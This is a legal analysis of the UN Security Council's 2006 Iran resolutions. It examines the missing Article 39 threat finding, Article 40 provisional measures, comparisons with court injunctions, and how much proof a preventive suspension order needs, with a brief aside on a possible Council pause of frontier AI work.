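Nico Krisch, who wrote on Chapter VII in a standard commentary on the Charter, sees a new practice in the Iran resolutions. According to Cullis, Krisch thinks Russia and China were trying to reserve explicit findings of a threat to the peace for military measures under Article 42 and allow sanctions under Article 41 without them. This explains the wording better than an implied finding does, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 39, which mentions Articles 41 and 42 together without distinguishing between them.

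### A finding supplied by earlier statements

The Council had said in general terms that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a threat to international peace and security, both in a statement by its president on 31 January 1992 and in the first paragraph of Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires states to keep terrorists and other private groups from acquiring such weapons. In *Dionysian Disarmament*, a study of the Council's arms control measures, Fry (2008) treats the two texts as a standing policy that covers all proliferation.

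If all proliferation is a threat to the peace and Iran's programme was a case of it, then the Council had made its finding before it took up Iran and did not need to repeat it. Wood and Sthoeger's view of general threats supports this argument, because they accept that the Council can respond to one with measures against a single state. Fry describes the general policy, but in discussing the Council's responses to nuclear tests, he writes that it still has to weigh the facts of each case.

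The weak point is the claim that Iran's programme was a case of proliferation. The Council wrote only of "proliferation risks". A country that enriches uranium for reactors under inspection has not acquired a weapon, and inspectors had not established that Iran was trying to. If a risk of proliferation were enough, the general policy would cover any country with an enrichment plant, including Brazil and Japan. The Council singled out Iran because of its record of concealment and the unresolved inspection questions, and no statement from 1992 or 2004 could have established those facts.

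The North Korean resolutions suggest that the Council did not regard its general statement as sufficient either. In Resolution 1718 it repeated the statement and then made a separate finding about North Korea, which would have been unnecessary if the statement were enough. In Resolution 1696, on Iran, the Council left out even the general statement, although it had used it in Resolution 1695 about two weeks earlier.

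India, Pakistan and Israel are also difficult to fit into this argument. Butt notes that all three built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced no comparable sanctions from the Council. After the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, the Council passed Resolution 1172, which Fry reads as requiring all states to refrain from nuclear testing, but the resolution did not impose sanctions. The general statement did not lead automatically to coercive measures, even when countries had openly acquired weapons.

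The Council also wrote in Resolution 1540 that none of the resolution's obligations should alter states' rights and duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The general statement in the preamble still stands, but this clause makes the resolution an awkward basis for suspending an activity that Iran claimed as a treaty right.

The earlier statements do show that the Council could have found Iran's nuclear programme a threat to the peace. Governments had accepted for years that the spread of nuclear weapons endangers peace, so applying that view to a particular programme would have been ordinary. Cullis, who criticises the Iran resolutions, agrees that the Council had full authority to declare the programme a threat, with or without an IAEA report, but objects that it did not do so.

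### The case that no finding was made

Article 39 states that the Council "shall determine" whether a threat exists. Critics take this as a condition for using Chapter VII. Because the Council made no such determination about Iran, they conclude that it exceeded its powers. Cullis says this is arguable. He contrasts the Iran texts with Resolution 1973 (2011), in which the Council expressly determined that the situation in Libya was a threat before it authorised force. Orakhelashvili goes further. He writes that the Council came very close to an Article 39 determination without making one, and infers that it knew it had no valid case.

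That inference seems too strong. The Council may have avoided the word because its members disagreed about war, the evidence needed or their relations with Iran. None of these disagreements would show that the members thought a finding was unavailable.

The critics' argument is also weaker against Resolution 1696 than against the resolutions that followed. The Charter does not state whether the Council must make a finding before it orders provisional measures under Article 40. A defender of Resolution 1696 could argue that the Council does not have to decide whether a threat exists before taking such an early, interim step.

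Wood and Sthoeger conclude that the Council "can and should" act under Chapter VII only after making a finding under Article 39. The governments that drafted the Charter intended the finding to come first, and the order of the articles reflects that. Belgium took the same position in 1947, when the Council was dealing with fighting in Indonesia. The Council has usually followed this order, though it has rarely cited the articles by number. When it demanded an end to the Iran–Iraq war in 1987 and an Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait in 1990, for example, it determined that there was a breach of the peace and cited Articles 39 and 40 together. Wood and Sthoeger list Iran as a possible exception in practice.

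Sanctions, by contrast, clearly required a finding under Article 39, which refers directly to measures under Article 41. The Council therefore needed one by December 2006, when it imposed sanctions in Resolution 1737. A defender could argue that Iran's refusal to obey Resolution 1696 had by then become the threat. Judge Ahmed El-Kosheri made a similar suggestion about Libya's refusal to hand over suspects in an airliner bombing. In his 1992 dissent in the *Lockerbie* case, he suggested that ignoring a binding Chapter VII resolution would itself threaten peace. But this argument helps only if Resolution 1696 was valid. The Council expressed concern about Iran's defiance, but it did not call that a threat either.

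Governments' behaviour is the best evidence for the other side. *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the UN's press record of the December meeting, shows that the vote was unanimous. Even Qatar, which had cast the only vote against the July order, Resolution 1696, supported the sanctions. When the Council approved the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, it released the country from its "obligations" under Resolution 1696, which implies that the order had been binding. The International Court of Justice also presumes, unless shown otherwise, that UN decisions are valid when they appropriately serve one of the organisation's purposes.

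What member states do matters more in UN law than it would under most treaties. Wood and Sthoeger write that the law of the organisation has developed mainly through this practice. Five resolutions over four years are some evidence that Council members no longer insist on an express finding before imposing sanctions, but they don't prove that the wider membership agreed. Aslı Bâli, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in a 2012 essay for the Middle East research publisher MERIP that the Non-Aligned Movement had repeatedly issued statements and resolutions supporting Iran's treaty rights.

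The resolutions contain no express finding of a threat to the peace, and the members appear to have left it out deliberately. The resolutions may imply one, but nothing in the public record shows that the members agreed on it. It is unclear whether the omission made the measures void. Most governments that had to apply them treated them as law, and no court has held otherwise.

### What depends on the answer

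If the Council lacked the power to issue the order, Iran broke no Charter obligation by continuing to enrich after the August 2006 deadline, and Reed's argument that the order overrode Iran's treaty claims fails. Iran would still have breached its safeguards obligations, but its enrichment would not have been illegal. Bâli makes the same distinction, though she considers the Council's authority beyond doubt. She traces the claim that Iran's enrichment was illegal to the Council's orders, not to any proof that Iran was working on weapons. She questions the orders' legitimacy, arguing that the Charter requires a threat and that the Council could have found one in Iran's case only by relying on suspicion about what the government might do later.

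The missing finding mattered to Russia mainly because of the risk of war. When the Council adopted the sanctions in December 2006, Russia's delegate stressed that the measures had to follow Article 41 and must not involve force (UN Security Council verbatim record, 2006). An express finding would not have authorised an attack, which would have required a separate Council decision under Article 42. But governments that favoured an attack could have quoted the finding as an official statement that Iran endangered international peace, even if Russia later vetoed any resolution authorising force.

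The wording also made it easier for the Council to agree, because governments that would not call Iran a threat could still vote for a text about risks and cite the IAEA's unresolved questions as specific grounds. Governments that wanted the Council to halt frontier AI work could try the same compromise. A resolution about risks might win nine votes and avoid a veto when one declaring a threat would fail. But a country that opposed the order could then argue, as Iran's defenders do, that the Council had used its strongest powers without first making the finding that the Charter requires.

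## Provisional measures under Article 40 and the order to suspend enrichment

The Council cited only one Charter article, Article 40, as its authority for Resolution 1696. Article 40 lets the Council freeze a situation while governments decide what to do next, and it is the closest thing in the Charter to a power to order a pause. Before 2006 the Council had used it mainly to stop armies from fighting.

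### What Article 40 allows

Under Article 40, the Council may "call upon the parties concerned" to comply with provisional measures that prevent "an aggravation of the situation". In *Tadić*, the judges described such measures as a "holding operation" with a "cooling-off effect", as Wood and Sthoeger recount in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*. The Council may choose any measures it "deems necessary or desirable", which is a low threshold because it need only consider a measure desirable.

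The Council may call for provisional measures before it decides on sanctions or force, but it can also skip them. The governments that negotiated the Charter in San Francisco in 1945 approved Article 40 on the understanding that the Council could go straight to enforcement. The Council sometimes does both at once, telling armed groups to lay down their weapons in the same resolution that imposes sanctions.

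Provisional measures must also be "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position" of the parties. A government that withdraws its army under such an order keeps its claim to the territory. But Wood and Sthoeger observe that one side can nearly always argue that a measure prejudices it, and they trace this difficulty to a Syrian statement of 1948.

Finally, the Council must "duly take account" of any failure to comply. Wood and Sthoeger consider this legally redundant, because the Council could act against the state anyway. But they see a political use for it, because defiance gives the Council a reason to act against a government it might not otherwise have treated as an opponent. Iran's case followed this pattern between July and December 2006.

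### From ceasefires to centrifuges

In Resolution 54 (July 1948) the Council "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 and gave the forces in Jerusalem twenty-four hours to stop shooting. Four months later it told the parties to negotiate an armistice "as a further provisional measure". In Resolution 598 (1987) it demanded that Iran and Iraq cease fire and withdraw to their own territory, and in Resolution 660 (1990) it demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. In each case the danger was a war already under way, it was clear what would make it worse, and the armies could comply within days or weeks.

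There was no fighting to stop when the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and the situation could worsen only gradually, over years, as Iran accumulated knowledge and enriched uranium. The order also applied only to Iran, whereas a ceasefire usually stops both sides. The closest thing to a mutual standstill was an offer by the six governments negotiating with Iran to suspend further action in the Council if Iran suspended enrichment. Britain's ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, repeated this offer there.

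There is still a case for using Article 40. Iran had kept most of its programme suspended until August 2005, so the order would have restored an earlier position, much as a troop withdrawal does. But the earlier suspension was voluntary, as the IAEA Board had acknowledged, which makes it a poor baseline for a compulsory order.

On the day of the vote, Spies and Burroughs (2006), of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, called the use of Article 40 a "curious formulation" and doubted that it would keep the situation from getting worse. Iran had said that it would drop the six governments' June offer if the Council passed a resolution, and that nobody could compel it to comply. In December, Japan's delegate told the Council that Iran had expanded its enrichment work and that the situation had worsened. Article 40 measures are meant to prevent that, and this one did not, though Iran might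 have expanded its work anyway.

### Resolution 1696 clause by clause

In the preamble, the UN Security Council (2006) reviewed the IAEA's reports of February, April and June. It noted that inspectors still had "gaps in knowledge" after more than three years, and that some unresolved issues "could have a military nuclear dimension". Using the language of Article 40, it declared itself "determined to prevent an aggravation of the situation" and said it aimed to make the suspension the IAEA had called for mandatory.

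| Paragraph | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls upon | Iran to take the steps in the IAEA Board's resolution of February 2006 |
| 2 | Demands | That Iran suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing work, research included, with IAEA verification |
| 3 | Expresses the conviction | That suspension and compliance would help towards a negotiated solution |
| 4 | Endorses | The six governments' offer of June 2006 |
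| 5 | Calls upon | All states to prevent transfers that could help Iran's enrichment, reprocessing or missile programmes |
| 6 | Supports; calls upon | The IAEA's investigation; Iran to follow the Additional Protocol and allow the extra access that inspectors want |
| 7 | Requests | A report from the IAEA's Director General by 31 August |
| 8 | Expresses its intention | To adopt measures under Article 41 if Iran has not complied by then |
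| 9 | Confirms | That such measures will be unnecessary if Iran complies |
| 10 | Decides | To keep the matter on its agenda |

The Board had set out five steps for Iran, but the Council used "demands" for only one, the suspension. It merely called upon Iran to take the others, such as ratifying the Additional Protocol. This wording matches the stated aim, which mentions only the suspension, and avoids Iran's objection to compulsory ratification.

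The Council's demands did not cover the heavy-water reactor at Arak. Spies and Burroughs thought the reactor was at least as great a proliferation risk as enrichment and found the omission suspicious, since enrichment was the one activity Iran had said it would not give up. The US ambassador, John Bolton, nevertheless told Iran after the vote that it had to suspend construction of the reactor, which the Board had only asked Iran to reconsider.

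After the vote, France's ambassador, who had co-sponsored the draft, referred to the suspension "requested" by the IAEA. That word is more accurate than "required", because the Agency could not compel a suspension. The Council's order therefore created a new obligation.

The demand has no date, and the deadline of 31 August comes from paragraphs 7 and 8. Missing it would not bring sanctions automatically, because the Council wrote that "further decisions will be required", and China and Russia could veto those decisions.

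Paragraph 5 fits Article 40 poorly because it is addressed to every state, not just the parties concerned. The Council softened it by asking governments to act within their national laws, and did not impose a binding trade ban until December.

### What the members thought they had adopted

The record of the UN Security Council's *5500th meeting* (2006) shows that Qatar voted no because of the timing. Its ambassador, Nassir Al-Nasser, called it a "legitimate demand" that Iran address concerns about its programme. But there was a war in Lebanon, and Iran had not rejected the June offer, only asked for more time. He saw no harm in waiting. Tanzania voted in favour, but it also regretted that the Council had not waited for the reply Iran had promised by 22 August. Neither country disputed the Council's power to issue the order.

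Members who voted yes explained the suspension in different ways. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said it was "not a goal in itself" but an "interim measure" to help the IAEA answer its outstanding questions. Jones Parry said talks could not succeed while Iran continued the activities that worried other governments. Bolton called Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons "a direct threat to international peace and security" and hoped Iran would abandon that pursuit.

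These explanations matter because a provisional measure is meant to last until some condition is met. The members agreed on what Iran must stop, but they gave different conditions for ending the measure. Churkin's was the end of an IAEA investigation, Jones Parry's was a successful negotiation, and Bolton's was a change in Iranian policy.

Several governments took care to protect Iran's treaty rights. Argentina said it had voted yes bearing in mind that the preamble reaffirmed the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Tanzania said the resolution was not meant to constrain this right, and that it had voted yes mainly because the text precluded the use of force.

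Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, spoke last. He had written on 28 July asking to address the Council before it voted, but the Council had refused, as it had in March. He complained that European governments had taken nearly five months to consider an Iranian proposal in 2005 but would not give Iran three more weeks to consider theirs. France's ambassador had already said that Iran had shown no willingness to discuss the substance in three meetings between the European and Iranian negotiators.

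### Whether Article 40 needs a finding first

The text of Article 40 does not mention a finding of a threat to the peace. If the article does not require one, the lack of such a finding in Resolution 1696 would matter much less.

Those who think a finding must come first rely on the Charter's history. The drafting committee in San Francisco expected the Council to use provisional measures in response to threats to the peace, and to keep sanctions and force for actual breaches and aggression. The 1946 sub-committee on Spain also listed Article 40 among the powers that required an existing threat. Coffey applies the same reasoning to Iran, arguing that mere "risks" belong under Chapter VI, which gives the Council no power to issue an Article 40 order.

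The case for acting without a finding is partly practical. Interim measures are meant to be quick, and a formal finding takes time and may inflame the dispute. A government that the Council has just named as a threat is likely to feel that its position has been prejudiced. Spies and Burroughs, who opposed the resolution, suggest that the Council may also have been developing a way to deal with breaches of arms control rules that fall short of a threat to the peace. They place this approach between Chapters VI and VII and derive its binding force from Article 25 and the Charter as a whole.

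Coffey also objects that the exception to Article 2(7), the Charter's rule on domestic matters, covers only enforcement measures, and she reads *Tadić* as holding that provisional measures are not enforcement. On that reading, the Council could not use Article 40 to interfere with a country's own fuel programme. The sub-committee of 1946, however, listed Article 40 under enforcement. In any case, Iran had accepted international inspection of its nuclear material by treaty and then evaded it, so the programme was hard to describe as essentially a domestic matter.

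The history supports the critics' view that a finding is required, but it is not decisive, because the drafters could have written that requirement into Article 40 and did not.

### Whether provisional measures bind

Article 40 uses "call upon", the usual verb for recommendations, and Article 39 refers to decisions under Articles 41 and 42 but leaves out Article 40. Both suggest that provisional measures are not binding. The judges in *Tadić* declined to decide whether they are.

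Wood and Sthoeger nevertheless conclude that such measures can bind. Article 41 also uses the phrase "call upon", and in 1966 the Council used that phrase to authorise force. If Article 40 allowed only recommendations, it would add nothing to Chapter VI, under which the Council can already make them. Governments have mostly treated the measures as binding. After the 1947 resolution on Indonesia, the United States said that it bound the parties because the Council had adopted it under Article 40. Other members denied that the Council had used Article 40, a defence that made sense only if measures under the article could bind. In 1987 Iraq accepted that Resolution 598 was binding. Iran refused to accept the resolution, but its objection was that the resolution was biased.

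The Council meant Resolution 1696 to be binding, although Spies and Burroughs said the word "decides" was strikingly absent from the text. They overlooked paragraph 10, which uses the word, but only in the formula by which the Council keeps an item on its agenda. Six days before the vote, Bolton told reporters that a resolution needed no "abbra cadabra" to be binding and that the Council could show its intention in other ways. Even Coffey accepts that the Council intended to create an obligation.

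She denies that it succeeded. On her reading, Article 40 rules out any provisional measure that prejudices a party's rights, and an order to stop enriching uranium prejudices the right to enrich it. But the same argument would invalidate most of the earlier orders. A ceasefire order, for example, stops a country from using force it may be entitled to use in self-defence. "Without prejudice" makes more sense as a promise that obeying the order will not weaken a party's claim later. The Council also recalled the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the preamble, which it had no reason to do if it meant to extinguish that right.

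Binding measures under Article 40 are easier to defend if the Council must first find a threat. Without that requirement, the Council could order any state to stop any activity because nine members, with no permanent member objecting, thought a halt "desirable". Wood and Sthoeger avoid this result by holding that the measures can bind but that a finding should come first. Anyone who defends Resolution 1696 while conceding that the Council made no finding has to accept the wider power.

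### The move to Article 41 and the length of the suspension

Iran did not stop, and on 23 December 2006 the Council adopted Resolution 1737 under Article 41. As the United Nations reported, the Council now "decided" that Iran should suspend its enrichment and reprocessing work. At the UN Security Council's *5612th meeting* (2006), Jones Parry said that members had met to "reiterate and expand" the mandatory suspension. The resolution extended it to heavy-water projects, including the Arak reactor, which the Council had left out of its demand in July. The resolution also banned trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of people and organisations involved.

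Wood and Sthoeger say that even if provisional measures under Article 40 could not bind, the Council could order the same steps under Article 41. Ordering a target state to stop an activity is not an obvious use of Article 41, because its examples are all measures that other states take against the target, such as cutting trade. But Wood and Sthoeger point out that the list is open-ended.

The move from Article 40 to Article 41 removed most of the doubt about whether Iran was obliged to suspend enrichment. Article 41 also does not require measures to be temporary or without prejudice to the parties' rights. However, the move made it harder to defend the lack of a finding that there was a threat to the peace.

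Zarif told the December meeting that suspension was "not a solution" but at best a stop-gap while the parties looked for one. Iran had already suspended for two years, he said, and the Europeans had used the time to ask for more suspension. He also read out what he said was a British Foreign Office letter of March 2006, whose author proposed making the suspension mandatory to remove Iran's argument that it was voluntary. If Zarif quoted it accurately, at least one sponsor saw the order partly as a way to strengthen its negotiating position. That motive is hard to reconcile with a neutral standstill, though it does not make the order unlawful.

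The Council did not provide for an end to the obligation until Resolution 2231, on 20 July 2015, almost nine years after it began. Wood and Sthoeger think Article 40 covers quick steps taken while the Council considers its response, and they doubt it can support even peacekeeping missions that last for years. By that standard, almost nine years is far too long for a provisional measure.

Formally, the suspension rested on Article 40 alone for less than five months. After December 2006, the Council no longer depended on the article or its guarantee. Members still talked as though the guarantee applied, with France calling the sanctions "reversible" and China calling them "limited and reversible". Iran's claim to enrich survived in law but lost much of its value, because Iran was not allowed to exercise it for nine years and had no fixed date for getting it back.

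Iran kept enriching, so the order set back its technical progress less than intended, but Iran lost its earlier legal position. It had been exercising a disputed treaty right with a poor safeguards record, but after July 2006 it was also in breach of a Council order, which became the basis for sanctions.

### Comparison with a court's interim injunction

Courts also issue orders to hold things in place until they can decide a case. The International Court of Justice calls them provisional measures, and national courts usually call them interim injunctions. In 2018, Iran asked the Court for such an order against American sanctions. Momtaz (2018), the judge Iran appointed, wrote in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Momtaz* that these orders are meant to prevent a dispute from getting worse and preserve both sides' rights until judgment. This purpose is close to the language of Article 40.

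Before ordering provisional measures, a judge normally asks whether the applicant has a plausible claim, whether the matter is urgent, and whether waiting would cause harm that no later judgment could repair. The Council need not apply these tests, and Wood and Sthoeger warn that its provisional measures serve a different purpose from a court's. But courts apply them because an interim order restrains a party that may turn out to be in the right, and Iran was in that position.

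The Council came closest to meeting the requirement of a plausible claim, because it had the IAEA's reports of concealment, false statements and possible military work. But it never stated which claim those reports made plausible. Undeclared uranium, a hidden plant and a decision to build a bomb are different allegations, and a court would have made the applicant choose among them.

The Council said almost nothing about urgency. Spies and Burroughs call the urgency "artificial", citing the IAEA, independent experts and the head of US intelligence for the view that Iran was still years from being able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. The timetable supports them. The Council set its deadline nine days after the date on which Iran had promised to answer the June offer, and a judge might well have adjourned for three weeks to wait for that answer.

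The argument about irreparable harm was much better. It rested on the know-how that worried Jones Parry, because nobody can make engineers forget what they have learned. This also answers part of the objection about urgency, because the engineers would finish learning well before any bomb was built. A short halt would have done Iran little harm. France's ambassador said in December that the suspended work had no credible civilian use in Iran at the time, and the six governments were offering help with power reactors and guaranteed fuel. As a pause of a few months, the order would have had a fair chance before a court that weighed the two harms, but that case became weaker the longer the order lasted. An English court would usually also make the applicant promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proved unjustified, and nobody made Iran such a promise.

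Courts generally hear both sides before granting an injunction. In an emergency they may grant one first, but they hear the other side soon afterwards and can cancel the order. Zarif spoke only after the vote, and the meeting ended when he finished.

An injunction also leads to a trial, where a judge makes a final ruling on who was right. The Council had not arranged any equivalent ruling. The report it requested for 31 August was to deal "primarily" with whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, rather than whether its programme was peaceful.

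## How much proof a preventive measure needs

The Council planned no later ruling on whether Iran's programme was peaceful, so what it knew in July 2006 had to be enough to justify the order. Its members knew a good deal about Iran's capabilities but much less about its intentions.

### Capability, suspicion and weapons intent

Capability is the technical means to do something, which for a bomb includes centrifuges, uranium and trained engineers. Weapons intent is a decision or plan to build one. In a December 2007 commentary, the Carnegie Endowment called it a basic rule of threat assessment to distinguish the two, because leaders who want nuclear weapons cannot build them without the means. A government can also have the means and no wish to use them. Suspicion is an outsider's judgement about intent, and it can be wrong even when there are good reasons for it.

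The Council had firm evidence of Iran's capability, because Iran was enriching uranium openly at Natanz. Iran's concealment and the questions inspectors had not resolved gave the Council good grounds for suspicion. It had little evidence of intent beyond documents that other governments had supplied and that Iran called fabricated. Fry describes a longer trend, in which the Council at first acted only when peace had been broken and later also acted against states simply for having certain weapons. The Council went further with Iran, since nobody had shown that Iran had any such weapons.

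The UN Charter sets no standard of proof for preventive measures. In a thesis on the practice of the International Court of Justice, Amanda Bills finds that the Court has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence of grave allegations and accepted "sufficient" evidence in other cases. Secretly building a nuclear weapon is a grave allegation, so by the Court's approach the Security Council would have needed far more evidence than it had. But the Court mostly decides whether a state has already broken the law, while the Council is supposed to prevent harm, and evidence of future harm is rarely conclusive.

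Coffey quotes a more modest requirement from Judge Rustam Sidhwa's separate opinion in *Tadić*, the case about the Yugoslavia tribunal. Sidhwa upheld the Council's decision because it rested on "a proper appraisal of the evidence" and was not arbitrary. Coffey doubts that the Iran decisions meet even this test. Article 34 of the Charter lets the Council investigate a situation itself, but the Council relied on the IAEA, which has no authority to decide whether a threat to the peace exists.

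Coffey is right that the Council did no fact-finding. But an inquiry may have added little, because the IAEA's inspectors had better access to Iran's nuclear sites than any new team was likely to get. It would have been most useful for testing the intelligence documents, which the IAEA had not finished assessing when it reported in February 2006.

### The argument for acting on suspicion

Someone who thinks the Council may order a halt without proof of weapons intent could argue as follows:

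1. Proof may come too late. A state that hides its plans can produce enough material for a bomb before anyone can prove what the plans were.
2. A suspension is reversible. A state that turns out to be innocent can go back to work, having lost only time.
3. The state holds the missing evidence. It can answer questions about its own programme more easily than inspectors can without its help.
4. The Council may therefore order a suspension because of serious unresolved questions, and keep it in force until the state answers them.

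Whether proof would come too late depended on how soon Iran could build a bomb. In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies issued a national intelligence estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iran's nuclear programme. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton 2013), a case study for the CIA, reprints its main judgments. The agencies thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, and was very unlikely to be able to do so as early as late 2009. On that timetable, the Council in 2006 had at least three years to look for better evidence. In 1993 Pieter Kooijmans, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, had asked whether sanctions fit the spirit of the Charter when the threat is not actual and efforts to settle the dispute are not exhausted.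 Coffey applies his question to Iran.

A defender of early action could reply that three years help only if inspectors are watching the right sites, and the US agencies thought Iran would probably make weapons-grade uranium at secret sites rather than declared ones. But this also weakens the case for the order, because a suspension at Natanz, which inspectors could already see, would not stop a plant that nobody had found. It might have slowed the training of engineers for such a plant, as Britain argued, but that is a smaller benefit than preventing a bomb.

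Centrifuges can be restarted after a suspension, but the political effects of ordering one are harder to reverse. According to Bâli's MERIP essay, before Resolution 1696 Iran was willing to accept a suspension as the outcome of negotiations, though not as a condition for starting them. After the vote, its chief negotiator, Ali Larijani, announced that Iran would never agree to one. The Council could lift its order at any time, but doing so would not restore Iran's earlier position.

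Reversibility also helps a guilty state, which can restart its centrifuges just as an innocent one can. The US agencies wrote that only a political decision by Iran to give up the goal of a nuclear weapon would plausibly keep it from eventually producing one, and that such a decision was "inherently reversible". A suspension therefore gives inspectors and negotiators time, but is worth little unless they use that time to settle the question that prompted it.

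The claim that the state holds the missing evidence affects the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the question stays open. The accuser normally has to prove the accusation, but there is good reason to relax this rule when the accused controls the buildings, records and witnesses, as Iran did. Otherwise a state could defeat every inquiry by staying silent, which would give it a strong incentive to do so.

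A state can be silent for other reasons, though. It may have lost or destroyed its records, as Iraq had, or it may be protecting a different secret. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran refused to discuss its computer modelling of high explosives because the work had strong conventional military uses. The IAEA accepted that some of this modelling had such uses. The suspected state also does not hold all the evidence, since other governments supplied much of the information on Iran's weapons work.

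Splitting the burden of proof would be fairer. The accusers would first have to give specific grounds that inspectors can check, such as a shipment, a building or a false declaration. The state would then have to answer those points, but would not have to prove that it has no secret programme anywhere. If it refused to answer, the Council could count the refusal against it without treating it as proof. Much of what the IAEA asked of Iran would meet this standard, though its demand for the whole history of the programme would not.

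### A worked example with invented numbers

The argument does not establish how strong a suspicion has to be for the Council to act. A simple calculation can give a rough idea. Its numbers are invented, and none is an estimate about Iran.

Suppose that letting a real weapons programme continue does 100 units of harm, and stopping an innocent programme costs 5. Let *p* be the probability that the programme is real, and *e* the chance that an order would stop a real one. On average the order prevents 100 × *e* × *p* units of harm and wastes 5 × (1 − *p*). Acting pays when the first figure is larger than the second, which happens when

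*p* > 5 / (5 + 100*e*)

The threshold is 5/55, or about 9 per cent, if the order works half the time, and 5/15, or about 33 per cent, if it works one time in ten. The table also includes a case in which the harm from stopping an innocent programme is 20.

| Cost of stopping an innocent programme | Chance that the order stops a real one | Acting pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 33% |
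| 20 | 1 in 2 | 29% |
| 20 | 1 in 10 | 67% |

The Council could act on a suspicion that is probably wrong if its order imposes little burden and often works. Most people accept this reasoning for fire alarms and product recalls. Stephen Hadley, who was President George W. Bush's national security adviser, later made a related suggestion to Treverton, that intelligence analysts should link their confidence in a judgment to how much the issue matters. He said that whether Iran was enriching uranium mattered more than whether it was designing a weapon.

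A low threshold means stopping many innocent programmes. If the Council acted only in cases at the 9 per cent threshold, it would stop ten innocent programmes for every real one it targeted. Since the order works only half the time, it would stop twenty innocent programmes for each real one it halted. The burden and the benefit still balance, because twenty times 5 is 100, but the innocent states bear the burden while other states get the protection. A government that expected to be among the twenty would have little reason to agree to the rule.

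The chance that the order works is also easy to overstate, because it should include only what the order adds. Suppose negotiations alone would have stopped a real programme four times in ten, and an order raises this to five in ten. The order adds only one in ten, which raises the threshold of suspicion from 9 per cent to 33. If an order makes a state expel inspectors or abandon talks, it may add nothing, and then no level of suspicion justifies it. Iran cut back inspections when the IAEA reported it to the Council and later ignored Resolution 1696, so the lower estimates of what an order adds look more realistic for a case like this.

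The Council also had no value for *p*. Inspectors had written that they could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared activities. That described their own knowledge, and would have been true whether the probability of a weapons programme was 2 per cent or 90 per cent. In 2007 the US agencies tried to avoid this ambiguity by separating how likely something was from how good their information was. For example, they judged with "low confidence" that Iran had "probably" imported some material usable in weapons. The IAEA gave the Council nothing comparable, so each government had to decide for itself how worried to be.

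### Iraq and the missing stockpiles

Governments dealing with Iran in 2006 had just been through the Iraq war. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any work on nuclear weapons, and let international inspectors check that it had.

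The grounds for suspecting Iraq were strong. It had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons. Inspectors soon uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that routine IAEA inspections had missed before 1991, so clean inspection reports in 1990 were not enough to rule one out.

The same history later led to a false alarm. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, without inspectors present or adequate records. Inspectors could estimate how much it had once made or imported, but they could not account for all of it. Because Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence it once held, it could not easily clear itself later, even where it was telling the truth.

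In November 2002 the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply, starting with a full declaration of its weapons programmes. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council the following February that it should not assume unaccounted-for weapons existed. The United States and its allies invaded in March without a new resolution authorising the invasion. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, reported that it had found no stockpiles.

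US intelligence agencies had claimed in October 2002 that Iraq had such weapons. Treverton writes that a presidential commission later found them "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments on the subject. The Senate's intelligence committee accused the CIA's leaders of groupthink and of failing to tell policymakers how weak the information was.

The Council's own finding in Resolution 1441 was easier to defend. Iraq had failed for years to give inspectors a proper account, which was a breach whether or not any weapons remained. Governments made a mistake when they treated a gap in the records as proof that Iraq had weapons. The IAEA Board avoided this mistake with Iran by citing only an absence of confidence.

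Iraq also shows why a cost of 5 may be too low. Its people lived under a UN trade embargo from 1990 until 2003, and then through an invasion. The comparison with Iran is limited, because Iraq had invaded a neighbour and faced much harsher measures than a pause in enrichment. But Iran also faced sanctions after it refused to suspend enrichment. Even for a low-cost order, the estimate should include the cost of enforcement multiplied by the chance that the state refuses.

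### What later evidence showed about Iran

In May 2005, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". That was still the official US view when the Council voted in July 2006, and a June 2007 draft of a new estimate largely repeated it. The agencies then received new intelligence and reopened their analysis, checking among other things whether Iran had planted the information to mislead them.

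In the final version of their 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until autumn 2003 and then stopped. They believed with moderate confidence that the work had not restarted by mid-2007. They did not know whether Iran intended to build a weapon, but they thought it was at least keeping the option open.

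This makes it hard to call the 2006 order either a false alarm or a success. Those who suspected Iran were right that it had concealed work on nuclear weapons, but the organised work had apparently ended almost three years before the vote. Those who said Iran was still pursuing nuclear weapons, as John Bolton had in the Council, claimed more than their own intelligence agencies could support sixteen months later.

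However, the Council had ordered Iran to halt enrichment, not weapons design, and the US agencies stated in a footnote that their finding did not cover Iran's declared enrichment work. Treverton points out that this work was the main target of American policy, because making the material takes longer than designing the device. The footnote got little attention when the White House published the main judgments in December 2007. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called them a "great victory" for Iran, and Bush complained that they had weakened support for sanctions. Even so, the Council adopted further sanctions in March 2008.

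That decision shows that the suspension depended little on proof of current intent. The government that had pressed hardest for Council action no longer claimed to know that Iran wanted a bomb, yet the Council kept the suspension and tightened the sanctions. Defenders can call this consistent, since the Council had originally acted on Iran's capability and the lack of confidence in its purpose, though critics can object that no evidence about intent was likely to help Iran.

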